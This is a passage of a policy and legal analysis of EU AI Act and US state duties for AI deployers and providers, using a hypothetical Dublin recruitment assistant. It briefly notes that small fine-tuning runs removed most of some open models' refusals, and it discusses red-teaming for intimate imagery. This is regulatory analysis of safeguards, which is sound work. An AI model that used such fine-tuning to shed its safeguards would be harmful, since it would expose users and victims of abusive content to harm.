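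The ban covers two kinds of material. The first is realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second is child sexual abuse material as an existing EU directive defines it. Recital 12 explains some of the limits on the first kind. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, or edits to an existing intimate picture that make it no more revealing or explicit, such as changing the background.

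For providers, Article 5(1a) bans supplying any system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It bans supplying other systems only when both of these conditions hold:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

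A capable image generator is therefore legal if its provider safeguards it well enough. Recital 12 lists the kinds of safeguard that could count. Providers can clean the training data and train the model to refuse. Safeguards for the running model include safe prompt design, output controls, checks on incoming prompts, and programs that classify and filter content. The rest are usage restrictions, abuse detection, and "notice and action", which lets people report material and get a response.

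This list matches the layers of protection around a hosted language model fairly closely, but it does not rank them or require all of them. The evidence on refusal training suggests that a provider would be unwise to rely on it alone.

Article 5(1a) requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. Recital 12 is more lenient and treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A recital guides the reading of an article but cannot override it. If authorities read "reliably" strictly, many general image generators could struggle to comply, because no known safeguard stops everything. If authorities follow the recital, they will have to decide how much reduction is sufficient, since neither text gives a number. In either case, "demonstrably" implies that the provider should have test results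 to show.

The safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". This clearly covers reworded prompts and well-known tricks, but fine-tuning is a harder case. It can remove safety training with little data and computing power, so the modification is technical but arguably not very significant. If it does count as significant, the provider of an open-weight image model can rely on safeguards that a user could remove in an afternoon. Otherwise, the provider needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which are much harder to build. Open-weight providers probably have the better argument for now, because retraining a model seems a more natural example of "technical modification" than rephrasing a request. Recital 12 also makes some allowance for them after a release, since the corrections it calls for depend on how the provider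 distributed the system, with open-source releases given as an example.

The rule for deployers is much narrower. They breach the ban only if they use a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material". This includes deployers that exploit a badly guarded system, bypass a good system's safeguards, or use an otherwise lawful tool for this purpose. It does not include accidental output or lawful work with a system whose provider should have guarded it better. For example, a marketing agency that makes product pictures with an unguarded image generator does not breach the ban, even if the generator's provider does.

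So the ban does not require a deployer to check a supplier's safeguards. But an organisation that offers an image generator to the public under its own name may well be the generator's provider, in which case it must meet the safeguard test itself.

The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so the ban does not appear to cover a teenager who uses an app to digitally undress a classmate. It still covers the app's provider. Criminal law, which the ban does not affect, would have to address the teenager's conduct.

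Organisations that test safeguards also need to be careful. Recital 13 accepts legitimate red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence, but it has no matching passage for intimate images of adults. A tester who needs to try requests for intimate images of adults would be safer using pictures of adults who have explicitly agreed to it.

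The Dublin assistant produces only text, so this ban hardly affects version A. The ban could matter more if the firm gave its staff a general assistant that can also edit photographs.

### Chatbot notices and labels

Article 50 requires the provider of a chatbot, not the deployer, to ensure that people are told they are interacting with an AI system. It divides the other transparency duties as follows.

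| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | It is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
| Mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way | Provider | Help with standard editing; output that does not substantially alter the input |
| Inform people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is operating on them | Deployer | Lawful systems for detecting, preventing or investigating crime |
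| Disclose that images, audio or video are deepfakes | Deployer | A lighter form of disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Disclose that published text on matters of public interest is AI-generated | Deployer | Someone has reviewed the text, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility |

People must get this information clearly, and no later than their first interaction or exposure. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had four extra months to add machine-readable marks. This period ended the day the ban on intimate material began, according to Jarovsky's AI governance newsletter, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

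In version A, applicants type questions to the assistant, so someone must tell them that they are talking to an AI. The firm is probably the assistant's provider and should assume that this duty falls on it. One clear line at the top of the chat is enough. Marking the replies as AI-generated is harder, because the firm depends on whatever marking the model's developer or the cloud company has built in. The firm should ask them what they provide.

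The deployer duties barely affect the firm. A ranking that only recruiters see is not published, and a job advertisement is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest. Even if it did, the exception would apply if a recruiter checked the text and took editorial responsibility for it.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on employment includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which covers the Dublin firm's ranking. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example.

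Article 6(3) takes a listed system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. The firm almost certainly can't use this exception, even if it argues that the ranking merely prepares a decision that recruiters make, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's personal aspects, including their performance at work, as profiling, and ranking applicants is a form of that. The question-answering part of the assistant might fall outside the high-risk category if the firm ran it as a separate system.

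From 2 December 2027, then, the firm will owe the duties in Article 26, unless the exemption for older systems applies.

| Duty under Article 26 | What it means in version A |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | The firm needs instructions written for ranking applicants |
| Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Recruiters must be able to depart from the ranking, and need time to read the applications themselves |
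| Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative | The firm must check which job descriptions and application documents reach the model |
| Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents | Someone has to look for patterns across many rankings |
| Keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months | The firm should store the assistant's logs itself |
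| Inform people when the system helps make decisions about them | Every applicant gets a notice, including those in Colorado |
| Cooperate with the authorities | The firm needs records that it can hand over |

Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at the workplace. The applicants are not the firm's workers, so this duty would apply only if the firm used the assistant to assess its own staff. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database.

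The duty to follow instructions depends on someone having written suitable ones. A deployer that buys a finished recruitment product can follow the instructions that come with it. But the maker of a general-purpose language model is unlikely to have explained how to rank applicants for a warehouse job, which kinds of application the model handles badly, or what a recruiter should check. If the Dublin firm is the provider of its assistant, it will have to write and follow these instructions itself.

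Human oversight could easily become a formality. Article 26 requires that the people who oversee the system have the authority and support to do so, but it doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing each application or a share of rankings that someone must check. A recruiter with ten minutes to pick five names from a list of three hundred has the authority to disagree with the assistant, but will rarely have time to find a reason to.

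Reporting serious incidents may prove the most demanding duty. Besides deaths and physical damage, the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination in hiring. If the firm finds that its assistant has been ranking women lower than equally qualified men, it may have to report this immediately, first to the provider and then to the national authority, even if it has already changed the prompt. Discrimination of this kind rarely shows in a single ranking, so a firm that never compares results across groups is unlikely to find anything to report.

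OpenAI and AWS keep their monitoring logs for far less than six months, and customers do not control those logs. The firm therefore needs its own record of the assistant's inputs and outputs. This record contains a lot of applicants' personal data, and data protection law can change how long the firm may keep it.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so their checks may be only as good as the provider's instructions. It contains no separate duty to test a model's refusals or its treatment of different groups. Article 9 makes testing before release the provider's job. A company that is only a deployer could therefore comply in full without ever running the repeated tests that the research on fine-tuning supports.

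The 2026 amendments make it easier to test for bias. The new Article 4a allows, but does not require, deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and the organisation must secure the sensitive data, keep other parties from accessing them, and delete them afterwards. In version A, the firm could meet the access condition by comparing finished rankings with applicants' ethnicity on its own machines, so that the sensitive data never reach the cloud company.

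Article 86 also gives applicants a right to an explanation. Anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The firm would have to explain how its recruiters used the ranking, but not the inner workings of the language model, which it could not explain anyway. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on a high-risk classification that does not apply until December 2027, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before then. The Act covers affected persons "located in the Union", so it is doubtful that an applicant in Colorado could use this right.

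### The fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a listed high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It binds three groups:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- deployers, public or private, that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

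Systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure are exempt.

The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also cover human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the national authority on a form that the European Commission's AI Office must develop. The deployer must also update the assessment when the facts change. Since July 2026, a deployer can refer to or copy relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law may already require.

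The Dublin firm does not need this assessment because it is a private company that mostly recruits for private employers. A public hospital using the same assistant to choose its own nurses would need one because the duty depends on who the deployer is, even though the risk to applicants would be much the same. The firm could still usefully borrow the list of questions, since it may need a data protection assessment anyway and most of the answers could be used in both.

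### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities supervise most deployers. The 2026 amendments made the AI Office solely responsible for certain systems, mainly those developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on, and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office supervises a deployer of these systems only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If the Dublin firm's recruiters used ChatGPT, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, and an Irish authority would supervise the firm. An Irish authority would also supervise the firm in version A, where the firm's own assistant runs on another company's model.

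An Irish inspector may find that the firm knows very little about the model. If an authority cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system for that reason, it can ask the AI Office to obtain the information. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which may have to request them from the deployer. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a rejected applicant, can complain.

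Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act gives these maximum fines, of which the higher figure normally applies:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Deployer duties for high-risk systems (Article 26) and transparency duties (Article 50) | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

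For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. If the Dublin firm had an annual turnover of €10 million, it could be fined at most €700,000 for a banned practice and €300,000 for breaching Article 26 or 50.

The list of fines leaves out Article 4, on staff training, and Article 27, on fundamental rights assessments. Member states must still lay down penalties for any infringement, so the penalty for breaching either article depends on national law and could be no more than a warning. The rule is stricter for companies under the AI Office, which can fine them up to the €15 million or 3% level for breaching any applicable provision, including those the list omits.

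Enforcement is uneven so far. In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the new ban on intimate material, The Brussels Times reported. Belgium plans to give its telecoms regulator the central role, but its parliament has not yet approved the law, and no vote is scheduled. The Belgian government attributes the delay to its decision to divide the work among several sectoral authorities, each of which must be formally appointed.

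## When does changing a model make a deployer answerable as its provider?

A company that fine-tunes a language model almost never becomes answerable as the model's provider under EU law. Under the European Commission's test, the fine-tuning must use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training, and ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. But the company is often the provider of the AI system it has built around the model, a role it can take on without changing the model's weights.

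The EU AI Act uses "provider" for both AI systems and models, but the tests differ. The test for systems depends on whose name is on the finished product and what the product is for, while the test for models depends on how much training was done by whoever modified the model. Neither test depends on whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Providers of systems

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that makes a model is the model's provider, and another company that builds the model into a product may be the system's provider. A firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is therefore normally the system's provider as soon as it offers the chatbot under its own name.

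Becoming the provider of an everyday chatbot adds few duties beyond the notices and marks in Article 50. But if the system is high-risk, the provider must manage its risks, test it before release, write technical documentation and instructions for use, and run a quality management system. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. In July 2026, the European Union extended the option of a simplified quality management system to all small and medium-sized companies. Previously, only the very smallest could use one.

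Article 25 deals with systems that another company has already put on the market or into service. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, gives three ways for a deployer or anyone else to take over a high-risk provider's duties:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
2. It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
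3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the simplest case. If a client of the Dublin firm offered the firm's assistant to applicants under the client's own name, the client would become the provider, although Article 25 allows a contract to allocate the duties differently.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Product liability law uses the same phrase for a separate question. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion,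 feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the vendor did not anticipate any of this in its assessment, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, lower the score needed to make the shortlist, or regularly retrain the tool on the past year's applications, which could slightly change how well it works for different groups. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. How these changes are classified depends largely on what the first assessment covered, so a vendor can save its customers some work later by writing a broad one.

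A change of purpose matters most for language models. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company sends a general-purpose chat system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of what it built the tool to do, even though it made no technical change to the chat system.

It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider when it gives all its staff a general assistant and some recruiters use it to compare candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, against the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. CERRE's members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold, but the worry is reasonable when a recruiter asks for a summary of one long CV. It is less convincing when a recruiter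 has the assistant compare every candidate's skills and experience, because the applicants then face much the same risk as from a purpose-built ranking tool.

Article 25 may be hard to apply to AI agents, which plan and use tools with little supervision, because it was written on the assumption that somebody chose the system's purpose. A general-purpose agent connected to a company's records might begin screening applicants although nobody deployed it for that. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how companies in the supply chain share responsibility.

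### Help from the first provider

When a new provider takes over under Article 25, the first provider loses that role for the system in question but has to cooperate. Since July 2026 the European Commission's text has spelled out what this includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

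A firm that fine-tunes a model could benefit most from the original developer's information about failure modes, because the developer may already know how well the model's safeguards survive further training.

The first provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Excluding high-risk uses can also keep the provider out of the high-risk rules. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Most providers of general-purpose systems will therefore presumably write a clear exclusion. A firm that uses such a system to rank applicants despite the exclusion takes on the provider's duties without help, and may also be breaking its contract.

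Read literally, the exclusion covers the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. The drafters probably meant it to cover only the duty to help, because that is the consequence they mention. The exclusion also makes little sense for a system that was high-risk from the start, so the vendor of a finished ranking tool should still have to help a customer that rebrands or substantially modifies it.

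Article 25(4) is another source of help. The provider of a high-risk system must make a written agreement with any company that supplies a component, specifying the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of components. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, so a developer could owe a written agreement even after excluding the other help. In practice, the developer could refuse to sign, and the firm would then have to find another supplier.

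It may also be unclear who should sign. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. A firm that uses a model through a cloud company contracts with that company, but the developer has much of the knowledge about the model's weaknesses.

### What developers must tell firms that build on their models

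Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to inform the firms that build on them, and it does not depend on high-risk use. It has applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. According to an FAQ by the European Commission, developers must supply this documentation without waiting for a request:

- the model's intended tasks and acceptable-use policy
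- its architecture, its size, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- instructions for integrating it, and the infrastructure and tools that this requires
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the developer selected them.

The documentation should let a firm understand what the model can and cannot do. The list does not specifically cover how well the model's refusals hold up after fine-tuning. A firm could argue that this is one of the model's limitations, but a developer could supply everything listed without mentioning it.

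Developers of free and open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. For the exemption to apply, the weights must be public and anyone must be able to use, change and share the model without paying. A licence that bars commercial use, or that requires separate permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. Because of the exemption, the Dublin firm could receive less documentation in version C than in version A, even though it has to supply more of the safeguards itself in version C.

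The AI Office has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a reporting channel for firms that build on general-purpose models, so a firm whose developer withholds the documentation can complain to the Office.

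### The one-third test for models

The Act's recitals accept that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes its provider. The European Commission's guidelines propose that a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than one third of the compute (the number of basic arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

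If a modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the line is one third of the threshold for the model's class. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk and 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models, so the line is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> or 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, respectively. Models normally exceed the threshold for their class, so these fallback figures are usually lower than the true line. A firm that stays below them does not need to know the original figure.

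A modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties. It must document its modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of those data. A modifier based outside the EU also needs a representative there. If the original model posed systemic risk, the duties are much heavier. The Commission presumes that the modified model poses systemic risk too, so the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

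The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* explains that an April 2025 draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. In May 2026 the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the final version of July 2025. The AI Office has since added an FAQ. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the FAQ says duties may shift depending on how much the model is modified and who has operational control of the result.

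### Working out the numbers

For many large language models, the guidelines accept a simple estimate of training compute *C*:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model processes in training. If the Dublin firm downloads a model with 8 billion weights whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took

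$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, and the line is a third of that. Suppose the firm fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8 \times 10^{17}$$

| | Operations | Multiple of the firm's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 |
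| Fixed line in the April 2025 draft | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | about 6,000 |
| Fallback line, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | about 70,000 |
| One-third line for this model | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 500,000 |
| Original training | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,500,000 |

The number of weights appears in both calculations, so it cancels out when the firm compares its own training with the original:

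$$\frac{6 \times P \times D_{\text{new}}}{6 \times P \times D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

For a model like this one, the test is therefore whether the modifier trains on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. The firm would need 5 trillion tokens, or roughly five billion applications. The Commission allows estimates to be off by 30%, but the firm is too far below the threshold for that to matter.

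### Is computing power a sensible trigger?

The Commission has several reasons for basing the threshold on compute, measured relative to the original model's training. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that a company can estimate fairly easily. A relative threshold treats modifiers of small and large models alike. A modification above the threshold has probably also used a lot of new data, which makes the copyright duties relevant. Most European companies that work with these models adapt existing ones, and a Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that companies making small changes should not be "unduly burdened".

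Under the rule, a small firm can usually tell within minutes that its changes to a model fall far below the threshold for becoming a provider. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The one-third rule is a poor measure of safety, though. The booking-support fine-tuning that removed most of the open models' strong refusals used only 5,000 pairs of messages. If each pair had 200 tokens, one pass through them with an eight-billion-weight model would take about 4.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, or one five-millionth of the one-third threshold in the example. The rule can also err in the other direction. A company could train a model on trillions of tokens in a new language, include enough safety examples to keep the refusals intact, and still become its provider.

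The European Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and it may use benchmarks in future. It does not claim that compute measures whether safety training survives a modification. The "systemic risk" category does not fill that gap for most models because it applies only to the most advanced ones. For those, the guidelines make the modifier responsible above the compute threshold because the original developer could not reasonably foresee changes that large. This implies that the developer should foresee smaller changes, including fine-tuning that removes refusals with little compute. A developer that hosts its model can test tuned copies for such changes, but one that has released the weights can do little afterwards.

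*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that what counts as a "significant change" is still decided case by case. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so a modification far below it could in principle still make someone a provider. This seems unlikely in practice, since the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will not bring them under these duties.

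An alternative is to test behaviour directly and make the modifier responsible as a provider if refusals fall by more than a set amount. This would measure the right thing, but safety scores vary with the benchmark and even with the random seed used in training, so a firm could count as a provider after one training run and not after another on the same data. The rule would also penalise firms that test carefully, because a firm that never measured its model would never discover that it had exceeded the limit.

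Another option is to look at who controls the weights, which the AI Office already treats as relevant. Control is a sensible basis for responsibility because it shows who can repair the model. But if control were the only test, every firm that tuned a downloaded model would become a model provider, however harmless the change.

Lowering the threshold would not help much either. The Commission would have to set it 500,000 times lower to cover the fine-tuning in the example. Firms above the new threshold would then have to write copyright policies and data summaries, and describe any testing they had done in their technical documentation. But for models without systemic risk, these duties do not require a particular safety test or a minimum result.

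A more useful rule would require firms to retest a model after fine-tuning and before people use it, without making them providers of the model. The Act already comes close to this for high-risk systems, whose providers must test them before release. But it does not specifically require a shop that tunes a customer-service chatbot on its old emails to check whether the chatbot still refuses harmful requests. The shop is the provider of a system that is not high-risk, and its fine-tuning is far too small to make it the provider of the model.

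### Versions B and C of the recruitment assistant

In all three versions, the Dublin firm is the provider of a high-risk system. The draft guidelines that Mayer Brown summarises support this, since they treat ranking and shortlisting as high-risk uses in recruitment. The firm has a provider's duties whether or not it fine-tunes the model, but fine-tuning changes what it has to test. In versions B and C, testing the original model is not enough, because applicants will deal with the tuned one.

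The firm's tests should certainly cover unfair rankings. It is less clear how far they must cover requests unrelated to recruitment, but the Act requires high-risk providers to consider foreseeable misuse, and the firm can easily foresee strangers typing harmful requests into a public chat window. If the firm plans to retrain the model every year, it should describe this in its first conformity assessment. Otherwise a later round of training could count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment.

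In version B, the firm may not even be the one modifying the model. The European Commission's guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, in which control of the weights is an important factor. When a firm fine-tunes a model over the internet, the host usually controls the weights. Either way, the firm can work out whether its fine-tuning would reach the fallback threshold, even if it doesn't know the model's size. If the model poses systemic risk, that threshold is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. With 10 million tokens of training data, the firm would reach it only if the model had about 55 quadrillion weights, far more than any existing model.

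In version C, the firm holds the weights and is clearly the modifier, but its fine-tuning is still 500,000 times below the threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* also concludes that a firm that modestly fine-tunes a model and sells the result under its own brand is the provider of the system only. If the firm had crossed the threshold, keeping the tuned model in-house would not have exempted it, because the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market when its internal use affects people's rights in the EU.

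The harder problem in version C is getting help from the model's developer. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, so on paper the developer of the downloaded model owes the firm an agreement. A developer that publishes its weights openly is unlikely to negotiate with one recruitment firm, so the licence may have to serve as the agreement, even if it promises no assistance. If the developer also qualifies for the open-source exemption from documentation, the firm will have to learn most of what it needs to know about the model by testing it.

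## What do United States laws and proposals require of deployers?

The United States has no general federal law on deploying AI, so a deployer's duties come mainly from the states. Most of these duties depend on what the model is used for, such as ranking job applicants or providing a companion chatbot, and fine-tuning the model rarely changes them. Several states go further than the EU AI Act by requiring anyone who offers a companion chatbot to have a safeguard for users at risk of suicide, whichever company trained the model.

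Colorado has come closest to a general law on automated decisions. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI act. Before that act took effect, the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026. The table shows the status of this law and the other main measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it mainly binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | Operators of AI companions | In force since November 2025 |
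| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developers and deployers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The largest developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers and developers of tools that influence important decisions | Due to apply from 1 January 2027; a court order blocks enforcement for now |
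| Colorado Chatbot Safety Act (HB 26-1263) | Operators of public chatbots | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
| California's automated-decision rules | Larger businesses that let software make important decisions | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | The largest developers | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | States, by limiting their power to regulate AI development | Proposal |
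| White House accord | Developers that signed it | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 |

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

SB 26-189 covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. Its duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

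The Act defines a deployer more narrowly than usual, as someone who does business in Colorado and uses such technology to influence these decisions. A Denver bank that uses a language model only to draft letters is therefore not a deployer under the Act. Small firms and non-profits get no general exemption (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

The Act also excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. It probably doesn't cover a recruiter who asks a general assistant to summarise a CV, but it does cover one who asks for the five best candidates. This distinction is clearer than any the EU has drawn so far for general assistants, though a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification can still affect the outcome.

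Before using a covered tool, the deployer must tell people that it uses one and how they can find out more. A prominent notice near the point of contact is enough, such as a link beside an application form. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it
- a simple way to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
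- an explanation of their rights and how to use them.

The person can then ask how to obtain and correct inaccurate data. They can also ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, the authority to overturn the decision, and enough information to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also look at the primary evidence and may not simply default to the output. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can have a wrong graduation date fixed but can seek a higher score only by asking for reconsideration.

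Deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. The EU requires only six months for a high-risk system's logs, though those are different records.

Developers must give deployers instructions and describe the tool's known limitations and training data. They must also announce "material updates", which include changes to a model's parameters that are likely to affect its performance in its intended use. A vendor that retrains its ranking tool may therefore have to warn its customers. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing safety drift. But this duty applies only when the developer marketed, configured or licensed the tool to influence such decisions, and the developer of a general-purpose language model will often have done none of these.

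Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's own duties. A breach is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, with a separate violation for each affected consumer. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a business 60 days to fix any violation he considers fixable, unless it was knowing or repeated. For the first budget year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time position. With so little money, the office will probably have to rely heavily on complaints.

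### What Colorado dropped

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that the state has dropped that duty, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis had criticised the Act's "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*.

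The change greatly reduces paperwork for businesses but removes the duty most likely to make a deployer test its model. A woman who receives a rejection notice under the new Act learns how the firm reached its decision about her, but not whether the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men.

The federal government has argued that such duties are themselves harmful. In its complaint against the 2024 Act, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it claimed that deployers required to watch for disparities would feel pressure to adjust their systems by demographic group. The pressure is real, since adjusting the results is quicker than finding out why they differ. But a deployer that measures a disparity can respond in other ways, such as by dropping a criterion that has little to do with the job.

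Colorado's SB 26-189 does not require deployers to test for bias, but they have good reason to, because the state's anti-discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with AI. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools.

### The dispute over the rules

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, must adopt rules on the rejection notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. According to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the process began with a first draft on 11 August, followed by a revised draft on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October.

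The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would make the notices much more specific. An employer would have to give a rejected candidate the principal reasons for the decision and any score those reasons relied on. Saying only that it had followed its internal standards would not be enough. If the tool had inferred something about the candidate, such as their social class from their address and past jobs, the notice would have to explain that inference. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores.

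Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that the August draft went well beyond the statute. That draft also offered the public a choice between two tests of when a tool materially influences a decision. The October draft adopted one of them and added a presumption that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome.

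Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. The objection is strong for hiring, where most people lose. Suppose the Dublin firm's assistant ranks 300 applicants, and a recruiter looks at the ranking but then picks five people entirely independently of it. An outcome is consistent if the recruiter picks someone in the assistant's top five or rejects someone outside it. The expected share of consistent outcomes is

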